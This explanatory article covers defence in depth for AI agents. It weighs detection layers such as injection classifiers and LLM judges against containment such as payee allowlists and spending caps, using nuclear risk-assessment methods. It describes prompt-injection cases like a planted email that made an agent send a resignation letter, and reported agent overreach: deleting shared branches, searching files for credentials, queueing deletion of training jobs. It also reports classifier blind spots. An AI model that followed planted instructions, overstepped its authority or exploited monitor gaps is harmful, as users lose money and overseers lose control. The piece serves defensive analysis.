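# Detection and containment in AI agents: how much risk each layer of defence removes

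## What detection and containment do in an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a web browser, an email account or a payment service. Because agents read content written by strangers and then act on real files and accounts, their developers use several defences at once. Some rely on detection, such as a filter that looks for malicious instructions in email, and these work only if they recognise an input or an action as bad. Others rely on containment, which limits what the agent can reach or do whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. An example is a bank account from which the agent can spend at most $500.

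### How an agent works and where harm comes from

An agent runs in a loop. Ordinary software passes the user's request to the model, and the model returns a tool call, such as one to open the newest email. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads on its next turn. The model can then propose another call, and the loop continues until it returns a final answer.

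Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent by four properties: it takes input from its surroundings, keeps state between turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its surroundings through tools or other agents. An agent that misreads a document can therefore delete a database, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTWARD*, divide an agent's run into initialization, input, memory, decision and execution, and warn that an attack often enters at one stage and does its harm at another. For example, a web page read today may leave an entry in long-term memory that steers an unrelated task weeks later.

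Harm has two sources. One is prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in content the agent reads so that it will act for someone other than its user. This is possible because the model receives both the user's words and a stranger's web page as text. Early injections were blunt commands, such as a line added to a Wikipedia article. Later ones are more like a con artist's deceptions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looks like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, but it includes a statement that the recipient's AI assistant is fully authorized to send an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for research on the day's emails.

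The other source is the agent's own mistaken or unauthorised action, with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the safeguards of the company's coding agent, separates overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but oversteps its authority, from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. It also lists a misaligned model, one with a goal of its own, as a possibility. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent began deleting branches on the shared remote server. In another, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which an agent queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.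 A filter that searches incoming content for planted instructions doesn't help in these cases, because the content contains none.

### One email, from the inbox to the bank

Suppose a bookkeeper tells an agent to go through last night's email and pay the invoices that are due. One message seems to come from a regular supplier. It includes a plausible invoice for $18,000, says the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, and adds that the accounts assistant may update the record and pay today. When the agent opens the message, its text is added to the model's input. The model treats the new account number as part of the job and proposes a transfer. The software executes the transfer, and the company loses the money.

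The case is invented, but most of its steps resemble documented ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI lists sending money among the possible effects of a successful attack.

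A defence can act at several points along this path, the earliest being when the content arrives. Software can remove, quarantine or label suspicious passages. In Claude Code, for example, a probe scans tool results and attaches a warning to any that look like an injection before the model reads them. The supplier's email is hard for any such filter to judge because it contains no odd command, and whether it is fraudulent depends on facts that are not in the message. OpenAI similarly reports that "AI firewalling", which sorts inputs into malicious and ordinary ones, does not usually catch fully developed attacks.

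If the email gets through, the model may still refuse to follow the instructions in it. Developers train models on known attacks to make refusal more likely. OpenAI reports that most of the attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses.

Once the model has proposed the transfer, an action gate can check the call before it runs. If the call passes the gate, the permissions of the account and the network still limit what it can do. The agent's bank login might allow it to draft payments but not send them, or to send only small ones. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends that builders start an agent with no permissions, grant each one deliberately, and let it last no longer than the task.

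An agent system can also ask a person to approve an action. Microsoft advises that fixed code, never the model, should decide when to ask, because an injected instruction could cause the model to skip the approval. The person may not read the request, however. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The company's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The size of this gap warrants some caution, because the testers had less to lose than owners working on their own code would, and because Anthropic sells the classifier. These caveats do less to explain the decline within sessions, where refusals fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

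Undoing the effect comes last. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, considers for any defence what people can still revoke, roll back or repair once prevention has failed. They can reverse nearly any edit to a file under version control, but may be unable to reverse any part of a settled bank transfer. In that case, the only useful form of undo is a delay before the money moves.

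### The dividing test

Detection can work only if a filter, model or person sees something wrong with the email or the transfer, whereas containment can still have an effect when none of them does.

| Defence | What it can do to the fraudulent payment | If nobody and nothing recognises the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Filter or label on content | Removes or marks the email | No effect |
| The model's refusal | No transfer is proposed | No effect |
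| Action gate that judges each call | Blocks the transfer | No effect |
| Action gate that permits only listed payees | Rejects the unknown account | Still rejects it |
| Limits on permissions, amounts and network | Prevent or shrink the transfer | Still hold |
| Human approval | Stops the transfer | The person approves |
| Undo | Recovers the money, if the bank still can | Nobody asks for it back |

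The two action gates sit at the same point and receive the same proposed call. One passes the call to a judge, a language model that reads it and gives a verdict. Claude Code's classifier works this way. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software withholds the agent's own explanations and all tool results so that neither those explanations nor text in the email can sway it. It must still decide whether paying $18,000 to this account is what the bookkeeper meant by "pay the invoices that are due". Such judges tend to go wrong on this kind of question. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

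The other gate has a list of payees and account numbers that the bookkeeper entered beforehand, and it allows payments only to those accounts. The attacker's account is not on the list, so the transfer fails. The gate does not assess whether a payment is fraudulent, so it would also reject a payment to an honest new supplier and let the agent pay a listed supplier twice.

A defence that uses fixed rules instead of a language model can still be detection. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a gate that uses 174 text patterns and no language model. The gate is detection because a harmful action that matches none of the patterns goes through. On cases outside the domain its rules were written for, it missed 52.9% of the actions it should have blocked. Unlike a list of forbidden calls, a list of allowed calls also blocks calls that nobody foresaw.

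However, an allowlist restricts an agent only by what it leaves out. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written their own rules for which shell commands could run without asking the user. Many of those rules allowed any Python or Node command, which is close to allowing anything. Claude Code's built-in list of safe tools is not containment on its own either, because it only determines which calls skip the classifier, and all other calls go to the classifier instead of being refused.

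Human approval is the most debatable entry in the table. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review that catalogues 452 safeguards for agents, classes 48 of them as containment, including human approval for sensitive actions, sandboxing (running the agent's code in an isolated environment) and narrow credentials. Approval does resemble containment in that the pause is compulsory, whether or not anyone suspects anything. But the pause only postpones the transfer, and stopping a wrong one depends on a person recognising it as wrong, so approval succeeds or fails as a form of detection. Undo also combines the two, because engineers must build the means of reversal in advance and somebody must notice the harm before using it.

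### Why developers stack layers

Defence in depth means relying on several defences at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses the US nuclear regulator's definition, under which no single layer, "no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". The usual picture comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *Human error* (2000) compares each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Measures that reduce the consequences of an error also count as slices, although only 14 of the 85 safety professionals surveyed in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) saw them that way.

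If the holes in one slice have nothing to do with the holes in the next, the chance that a bad case passes every layer is the product of the layers' separate chances of missing it, a rule that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states explicitly. Readers of the picture easily assume this independence. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, take ten layers that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, and once in ten if they coincide perfectly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers", and nearly all of the benefit depends on the layers being independent. Reason gives grounds to doubt that they are, since he observes that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns and that one bad design decision can leave lasting weaknesses.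 For agents, Yang found that two judges which each missed 10.5% of harmful actions both missed 5.2% of them, where independence predicts 1.1%.

### The basic rates

The miss rate of a layer is the share of bad cases that it lets through. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks or flags. Either rate is easy to bring to zero alone, by blocking everything or by blocking nothing, but reducing one can increase the other. In Claude Code's classifier, a fast first stage, tuned to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of ordinary tool calls at Anthropic. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first has flagged. It reduced false alarms to 0.4%, but misses rose from 6.6% to 17% on real overeager actions and from 1.8% to 5.7% on synthetic attempts to leak data.

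A miss rate therefore depends on both the layer and the cases it is tested on. The same classifier misses 17% of a set of real overeager actions and 5.7% of another set. Because the first set has only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The miss rate also depends on how answers are scored. Some judges answer "review", which passes the case to a human, and Yang found that counting this answer as a miss instead of a catch reversed five conclusions of the study.

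The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach their goal with the stated defences in place. It usually measures a whole stack, which is all of an agent's layers working together in their deployed order. If a filter misses a malicious email but the model ignores it, the filter has missed an attack, but the attempt does not count as a success. For this reason, *AgentShield* (2026), which reports that its detector caught 117 of 129 successful attacks, does not compare that figure with the attack success rates published for rival defences.

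Comparing attack success rates with and without a layer shows how much the layer contributes against the attacks tested. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with an automatic reviewer checking its actions, so the reviewer removed roughly two thirds of the successes. Against Anthropic's newest models, the rate was 0.09% without a gate and zero with one. This second comparison provides very little evidence about the gate's effect, because almost no attacks succeeded without it. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Anthropic model, not any of the systems tested.

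Residual risk is the expected harm that remains with all layers in place. To calculate it, we multiply the number of bad cases of each kind expected in a year by the share that pass every layer and by the average loss when one does, then add the results. If the bookkeeper's agent meets 1,000 fraudulent invoices a year, pays one in a hundred, and loses $18,000 each time, the residual risk is $180,000 a year. A better judge that halves the attack success rate reduces it to $90,000. Capping each payment at $500 with the original judge reduces it to $5,000, if attackers lower their demands to fit and still succeed one time in a hundred. The attack success rate is unchanged in that case, but the bookkeeper has to pay every larger invoice by hand.

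## How to divide an agent's defences into layers and calculate what each removes

The attack success rate of a whole stack is enough to estimate residual risk. To work out how much each layer contributes, an owner has to measure how often attacks that reach each defence get past it.

### The event tree and the loss formula

Engineers who assess nuclear plants draw these paths as an event tree. The tree begins with an initiating event, such as the arrival of a fraudulent invoice, and splits at every layer into one branch where the layer works and one where it fails. If the content filter catches the bookkeeper's invoice, the path ends without loss. If the filter misses it, the model either refuses the instruction or proposes the transfer. A proposed transfer goes to the action gate, and if it passes, the bank account's limits determine how much money can leave.

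To get the probability of a path, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the branches along it. Each path also ends in a loss, which may be zero. The residual risk, or expected yearly loss, is then a sum over the paths from every kind of initiating event:

Expected yearly loss = Σ ( f × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ × L )

The sum runs over scenarios, which are paths that end in harm. For each scenario, f is the number of attempts a year and L is the loss at the end of the path. The first layer misses a share m₁ of the attempts, the second misses a share m₂ of those that get past the first, and so on.

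That condition on m₂ matters because if a filter removes all the clumsy forgeries, only the good ones reach the gate, and it may miss a far larger share of them than it missed in a test on a mixed set. An analyst can use separately measured miss rates only if the layers fail independently.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used the same structure when it assessed severe accidents at five commercial power plants. It estimated how often the core would be damaged, how the containment structures would perform, and how large the releases and their consequences would be. It then calculated overall risk by multiplying accident frequencies by consequences.

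Different initiating events need different trees. When a coding agent starts deleting branches because it has misread its user, there are no planted instructions for a filter to detect, so the filter's miss rate in that tree is 100%. The same filter may catch most of the attacks in the tree for malicious email.

Detection can lower only the miss probabilities in the formula. If a filter misses an email, the loss is as large as it would have been without the filter. Containment can lower either a probability or the loss, L. A list of permitted payees lowers a probability, because it blocks almost every payment to a stranger's account. A spending cap may reduce L without changing the attacker's chance of success.

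The expected loss is an average, so a hundred losses of $1,000 count the same as one loss of $100,000. A small firm that could survive the hundred small losses might not survive the single large one. Such a firm should look at the worst paths in the tree as well as the total, which it can do because the tree lists each path's probability and loss.

### What counts as one layer

Chemical engineers developed layers of protection analysis in the 1990s as a simpler alternative to full event trees. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time, such as a cooling failure that ruptures a vessel, and estimates how often the cause occurs. The analyst then assigns each protective layer a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. The reciprocal of this probability is the layer's risk reduction factor. If cooling fails once in ten years, operators fail to respond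 to the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve sticks one time in a hundred, the vessel ruptures about once in 10,000 years. If that is more often than the company can tolerate, the analyst adds a layer.

This multiplication is valid only for layers that meet certain conditions. Each layer must be able to prevent the consequence by itself, whatever caused the event and whether or not the other layers have failed. Someone must also be able to check, through tests or records, that it performs as claimed. The method carries over easily to agents, because a layer's probability of failure on demand is its miss rate, but many of an agent's defences meet these conditions poorly.

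Several things that look like layers cannot stop anything on their own. A warning label on a suspicious web page has no effect unless the model acts on it, so the label and the model's refusal count as one layer. A log that a security team reads in the morning cannot stop a transfer that settles overnight. The two stages of Claude Code's classifier also count as one layer, because the slower stage can release a call that the faster stage flagged but cannot stop one that the faster stage let through.

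A defence also gets no credit if it depends on whatever caused the initiating event. If the agent misjudged what its user wanted, for example, the model's refusal gets no credit because it would rely on the same faulty judgement. A payee list gets no credit either if the agent can edit the file that contains it.

Showing that a layer is independent of the others is harder. Two judges built on the same language model may miss the same attacks, and a person who approves payments from the agent's own summary relies on that summary being accurate. A payee list held at the bank is more independent. Nothing in an email can change it, and it works the same whether or not the email filter has failed. It would still share a weakness with the spending cap if one administrator password controlled both.

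Containment does better on the last test. An owner can check a $1,000 cap by trying to send $1,001. To check a judge, the owner has to run it on a sample of cases, and the result applies to cases like those in the sample. A relief valve's failure rate is based on records of many similar valves over many years, whereas a developer may replace the model behind a judge several times a year.

Layers of protection analysis gives no separate credit to a safeguard that fails the independence test. This rule errs on the safe side by understating protection, since two judges with overlapping blind spots usually catch more than one does. Reliability engineers can give partial credit by measuring the overlap, for example with a beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with others.

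### An example with independent layers

Suppose that an agent faces 1,000 attacks a year and that each would cost $10,000 if it succeeded. Without defences, the yearly loss is $10 million. The owner can install a detector that scans incoming content and an action gate that checks each proposed call. Each misses 10% of attacks, and we assume for now that their failures are independent. The owner can also cap the account so no attack can take more than $1,000.

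| Layers in place | Successful attacks a year | Loss from each | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $10,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Detector only, or gate only | 100 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cap only | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Detector and gate | 10 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Cap with either the detector or the gate | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| All three | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

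If the owner installs the detector first, it reduces the loss by $9 million, and adding the gate removes another $0.9 million. Installing the gate first swaps these figures. Each defence stops nine-tenths of the attacks that reach it, but fewer attacks reach the second one. This also skews the logs. If the detector runs before the gate, it records 900 blocked attacks a year and the gate records 90, so someone comparing the logs could wrongly conclude that the detector is ten times as useful.

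The cap alone saves as much money as the detector alone, but every attack still succeeds, so an evaluation that reports only the attack success rate would show no benefit from the cap. If the owner caps each payment rather than the total, an attacker can still take the full amount by sending ten payments of $1,000.

### How much credit each layer deserves

The value of the detector in this example could be $9 million or $0.9 million, and both figures are correct answers to different questions.

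The detector removes $9 million when measured alone. This figure is useful to a developer who has no defences and is choosing one. It can't be used to divide the benefit of a stack among its layers, because the amounts for the detector and the gate would add up to $18 million when only $10 million was at stake.

The detector removes $0.9 million a year in losses when measured last in, with the gate already working. This figure is based on added coverage, the bad cases that a layer stops and every other layer lets through, which here is 90 attacks a year. Last-in credit is the right figure for deciding whether to keep paying for one layer, but it can mislead an owner who is considering removing several. Removing only the detector or only the gate adds $0.9 million a year in losses, while removing both adds $9.9 million.

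The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average of what a member adds to a group, taken across every order in which the members could join. The detector removes $9 million of loss if it is added first and $0.9 million if it is added after the gate, so its share is $4.95 million, and so is the gate's. These shares add up to the $9.9 million that the stack removes, which makes them suitable for dividing a budget or credit between teams. However, no decision about the detector would change the loss by $4.95 million. The shares also depend on which other layers are included. Adding the cap reduces the detector's share to $3.33 million, even though the detector works as well as before. The calculation also requires the loss for every combination of layers, of which there are eight for three layers and 1,024 for ten.

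*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a study for the NRC by Vesely, Davis and colleagues, defined two measures for evaluating the importance of containment and other safety functions in nuclear risk assessment. Risk achievement worth compares the risk if a feature failed with the present risk, to identify the features whose reliability matters most. Risk reduction worth compares the present risk with the risk if the feature were perfect, to identify the improvements that could help most. *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) applied such measures to human actions as well as design features, so they could also be applied to a person who approves an agent's payments.

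If the detector failed completely, the yearly loss would rise from $100,000 to $1 million, so its risk achievement worth is 10, as is the gate's. When layers are independent and form a single chain, risk achievement worth equals the risk reduction factor from chemical engineering, because both are one divided by the layer's miss rate. It does not depend on the order of the layers or the money at stake. Adding the cap leaves the detector's risk achievement worth at 10 but cuts its last-in value to $90,000. Risk achievement worth therefore measures how heavily the stack relies on a layer, but is a poor guide to how much to pay for it.

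| Measure | Detector, with the gate also in place | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | $9 million | What would it remove as the only layer? |
| Last in | $0.9 million | How much would the loss rise without it? |
| Shapley value | $4.95 million | What is its share of the total reduction? |
| Risk achievement worth | 10 | By what factor would the loss grow if it failed? |
| Risk reduction worth | No upper limit | By what factor would the loss shrink if it were perfect? |
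| Fussell-Vesely importance | 100% | What share of the remaining loss involves its failure? |

The last two rows would be the same for the gate, because a perfect version of either layer would end all losses. These measures distinguish between the layers only when some harm bypasses one of them. Suppose that the agent also makes 20 mistakes each year, costing $10,000 each. The detector cannot catch these, because no one has planted anything. The gate again misses 10%, which adds $20,000 and brings the total loss to $120,000. A perfect detector would reduce that loss by a factor of six, to $20,000, whereas a perfect gate would eliminate it. The gate is therefore the better candidate for improvement, even though the two layers' risk achievement worths are close, at 8.5 for the detector and 10 for the gate.

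The NRC advisory committee letter *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* reports that engineers most often use risk achievement worth and Fussell-Vesely importance, and that an expert panel makes the final classification. Among the pitfalls listed in the NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a guide for plant owners who want to change the terms of their licence, is that measures for single components can dismiss every member of a group that matters greatly as a whole. Adding up last-in credits leads to the same mistake. Another pitfall is assuming that operators will nearly always recover from a fault, which makes the equipment involved appear unimportant. An agent's owner who assumes that almost any action can be undone would undervalue every earlier layer in the same way. Where possible, the NRC prefers recalculating the total risk with the proposed change in place. For an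 agent, that means running the loss formula with and without the change.

### Holding false alarms and lost tasks equal

These credits leave out the burden a layer places on its users, such as false alarms, so comparing layers by credit alone favours whichever one its developers tuned most aggressively.

Suppose that the agent in the example also performs 100,000 harmless tasks a year, that the detector wrongly blocks 1% of them, and that each blocked task costs $50 in delay. The detector then costs $50,000 a year. As the only layer, it removes $9 million of harm, so the cost hardly matters. If the gate and the cap are already in place, it removes only $90,000. At a false alarm rate of 2%, it would then cost $100,000 and leave the owner worse off. Each additional layer has less harm left to remove but still blocks about as many harmless tasks. If the layers are independent, their combined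 miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates, while their combined false alarm rate is nearly the sum of their individual rates. For example, two layers that each block 1% of harmless tasks together block about 2%.

Containment can block harmless work, just as a detector's false alarms do. A $1,000 cap raises no alarms, but it blocks every honest payment above $1,000. If 3% of the firm's invoices are that large, the fair comparison is with a detector tuned to block 3% of harmless payments. To compare layers, an evaluator can run them on the same harmless tasks, adjust each until the agent completes the same share, and then compare the losses from attacks. If a layer has no setting to adjust, the evaluator can put a price on each lost task and add it to the yearly loss. Layers that block the same share of tasks may still do different amounts of harm, because a detector's errors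 fall on miscellaneous tasks while a cap always blocks the largest payments, which may be the most urgent.

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers of defence for government chatbots. It multiplies the layers' failure probabilities, with an allowance for correlation, and argues that together they could make successful attacks ten to a hundred times rarer than a single layer would. In a simulation of 1,436 scenarios, four of the layers together caught 72.9% of attacks and raised alarms on 13.8% of harmless messages. They missed 27.1% of attacks, which is a risk reduction factor of about 3.7. This result offers little support for the theoretical claim, but it doesn't refute it either, because the simulation left out three layers and the claim concerns improvement over a single layer. The paper also reports a false alarm rate of 2.9% when the system only flags doubtful messages instead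 of blocking them. The 72.9% is the raw detection rate, so it belongs with the raw false alarm rate of 13.8%, not with the 2.9%.

### Separate targets for core damage and containment failure

Under the loss formula, an owner can offset weak containment with better detection, or the reverse, as long as the total is low enough. Nuclear regulators in the United States restricted that trade. In their event trees, damage to the reactor core is a midpoint. Many systems exist to prevent it, and the containment building is meant to hold the radioactive material if they fail.

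The NRC set out its numbers in two memoranda of June 1990 by its secretary, Samuel Chilk. Chilk (1990), in *SECY-89-102*, gives an overall guideline of less than one large release per million years of reactor operation, with separate objectives for prevention and mitigation beneath it. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years. For a new generation of designs, the commissioners also accepted an objective that containment should fail in no more than one in ten cases of core damage. This was meant to ensure an "appropriate multi-barrier defense-in-depth balance". Without separate objectives, a designer could meet the guideline for releases by making core damage very rare while leaving the containment weak.

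The numbers are not quite consistent, because one in 10,000 multiplied by one in ten is one in 100,000, ten times the guideline for large releases. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, since the commissioners had not yet agreed on what a large release was, and not every containment failure would necessarily cause one. Reactor vendors were aiming for core damage less than once in 100,000 years, which would have closed the gap. The commissioners welcomed this aim but refused to base new requirements on it.

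They also refused to make the containment objective a requirement. *SECY-90-16* (Chilk, 1990) records that the objective was a basis for guidance and should not discourage accident prevention. A conditional target can discourage prevention because eliminating the milder accidents may leave those most likely to break the containment. Containment then fails in a larger share of core damage cases, even though total risk has fallen. An agent's action gate could likewise appear to get worse after the owner installs a good filter in front of it.

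*The Containment Performance Goal, External Events Sequences, and the Definition of Containment* (Taylor, 1992) describes a test that designers could use instead of the one-in-ten figure and that doesn't involve a probability. The reactor containment must stay leak-tight for 24 hours after core damage begins and continue to act as a barrier to uncontrolled release after that. This kind of test suits a sandbox because nobody can estimate a sandbox's chance of failure well. The owner can specify what it must withstand and for how long, and then test it.

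The NRC's current guidelines for changes to existing plants keep the two parts separate. They use a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year and a large early release frequency of one in 100,000, and the NRC expects a proposed change to satisfy the guidelines for both. A change that weakened only the containment would not affect the core damage frequency but could still push large early releases over their limit. The NRC also asks owners to preserve a "reasonable balance" among layers, which it distinguishes from an equal division.

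Prevention and mitigation in a reactor do not correspond exactly to detection and containment in an agent. A payee list, for example, is containment, yet it prevents the harmful payment. The closest equivalent for an agent would be one target for how often harmful actions run and another for the loss when they do. In the worked example, the targets could be 1% of attempts, which the detector and gate meet together, and $1,000 per successful attack, which the cap meets.

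### The dispute over mandatory containment

If the calculation shows that prevention is good enough, it is not obvious why a nuclear plant needs a containment building. A paper by Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers, included in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), describes two schools of thought on this question.

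Structuralists derive a plant's defences by repeatedly asking what would happen if a barrier failed. They say designers must provide containment and emergency plans "regardless of our assessment of the probability that they may be required". They accept risk calculations as a measure of how well the layers work, but not as a reason to leave one out. Rationalists begin with numerical safety criteria, calculate whether the plant meets them, and examine how uncertain the result is. They then add defences to compensate for what the calculation may have missed. The committee acknowledged that, on this view, a plant could conceivably meet the limit on large early releases without a containment.

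According to the paper, the structuralist approach had served safety well but had sometimes imposed excessive burdens, and it had overlooked some important accident sequences until engineers began to calculate risk. The rationalists' calculations also have gaps. Fire assessments at the time left out smoke damage to equipment, and in such cases the committee favoured prescribing barriers without waiting for a calculation.

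The worked example shows why uncertainty can favour containment. An owner who already has the detector and the gate can reduce the yearly loss from $100,000 to $10,000 by adding either a third independent detection layer that misses 10% or the $1,000 cap. But if every detection layer in fact misses 30%, the yearly loss is $270,000 with the third detection layer and $90,000 with the cap. If attackers find a way past all detection, it is $10 million with the third detection layer and $1 million with the cap. This argument depends on the owner being surer of the cap than of the detectors. If the cap has a loophole and the detectors work as measured, the yearly loss is $100,000 with the cap and $10,000 with the third detection layer.

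The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested a way to turn this reasoning into a rule. In its illustration, core damage occurs once in 10,000 years, and a containment that fails half the time would generally be enough to meet the goal for early deaths. The committee also wanted to limit the uncertainty of the release estimate. If the estimate were too uncertain, the designer would have to improve the containment or reduce the estimated releases until the remaining uncertainty was acceptable. The four authors recommended a compromise, with structuralist requirements for the main lines of defence and rationalist methods below that level, although they expected the rationalist approach to provide the stronger foundation in the long run. They conceded that neither approach can reliably show when a plant has enough layers. In 2016 the NRC's commissioners directed that there should be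 no formal agency-wide criteria for adequacy, according to a comment by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, which the NRC published.

The newest US licensing rules combine the two positions. They are optional for applicants and, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*, took effect in April 2026. Their definition of defence in depth in the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, requires at least two independent and redundant layers, as structuralists do. The stated purpose of the layers is the rationalists' one, to compensate for uncertainties.

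Dana Powers, one of the four authors, thought some activities could do without such a general requirement. According to an NRC record, he argued this about companies that handle nuclear materials outside reactors, because in many cases the worst consequences are easy to bound, operating experience is plentiful, severe accidents develop slowly, and the physical uncertainties are modest. An agent that can only save drafts for a person to send comes close to meeting these conditions. A bookkeeping agent with unrestricted access to a bank account doesn't, since a transfer can settle before anyone notices it and there is little experience with such agents. Capping the account would bound the consequences, so the owner would have less need of further layers.

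## Detection: what it catches, what it misses and what follows an alarm

The loss formula requires a miss rate for every layer. A detector's miss rate depends on the text it receives, the alarm threshold its owner sets, and the attacks that arrive. A planted instruction travelling from the inbox to the bank can meet a classifier that scans incoming content, the agent's own model, pattern rules on the proposed action, a judge that reads the action, and a monitor that follows the whole run.

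### Classifiers on incoming content

The first detector to run is usually a small language model that only classifies text. Before the agent reads a tool result, such as an email or a calendar entry, the software passes it to this classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default, the software drops the text or stops the task. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

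Such classifiers are fast. PromptGuard 2, part of Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall, takes about 92 milliseconds to process 512 tokens (a few hundred words), as Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues report in *LlamaFirewall* (2025). In their own test on English jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules, PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless prompts.

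Classifiers do worse on the text that agents actually read. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen classifiers on three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office, travel, banking and chat tasks, τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and code answers. Liu first ran the correct tool calls for each task with no attack present, so that the results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, repeated the calls, and labelled as hostile every result that changed.

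In this selection from Liu's results, the first two columns of figures use each classifier's default threshold. The last three use the threshold at which each classifier flags 1% of the harmless text.

| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | Missed, AgentDojo | Missed, τ-bench | Missed, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
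| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 30.6% | 42.1% | 89.6% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 27.8% | 84.8% | 96.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 79.9% | 4.8% | 42.8% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 97.9% | 47.3% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 99.5% | 89.9% | 99.3% |

PIGuard, which was trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, was the best of the fifteen classifiers on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. Familiar wording alone did not help it. Its training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and it caught 52.1% of the results containing those attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Its training data had no detectable overlap with any of the three benchmarks, but it did include instructions planted in documents and tool results. An owner can therefore expect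 a classifier to work on text that has the same form as its training data, but should be wary of relying on it for other text.

False alarm rates were more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, but tests on ordinary prose did not predict them. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of harmless τ-bench results. PIGuard gave the maximum score to a tool result that contained only a notice that a password had changed. Help Net Security's practitioner's guide, *Engineering trust*, recommends a Protect AI detector for screening what agents read but gives no measurements. Liu's figures suggest that readers of the guide who install v2 will have to choose between stopping most harmless tasks and missing nearly every attack.

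Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar weakness in classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of the text. Fomin measured how often a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless text. When trained and tested on the same 18 datasets, a classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B did so 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held one dataset out of training at a time and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%. Classifiers built on three other models lost between 8 and 16.5 percentage points. One likely reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise a dataset's formatting, which is enough to identify attacks when every sample in the dataset is an attack.

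The classifiers in Liu's test most often missed requests for an unrelated, harmless-looking task. Apart from PIGuard, the best classifier missed 61% of these in BIPIA. The bookkeeper's fraudulent email may be even harder to detect, because its request is part of the job. Liu's miss rates are also optimistic, because Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless text used for the test, and an attacker who adapts to a classifier would get more through.

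### The agent's own model

If the classifier lets the email through, the agent's model reads it along with the user's request and everything else in the run. The model does not produce a separate verdict on the email, so the owner has no threshold to adjust. The model's next tool call is the only evidence of whether it treated the email's instruction as coming from someone other than the user.

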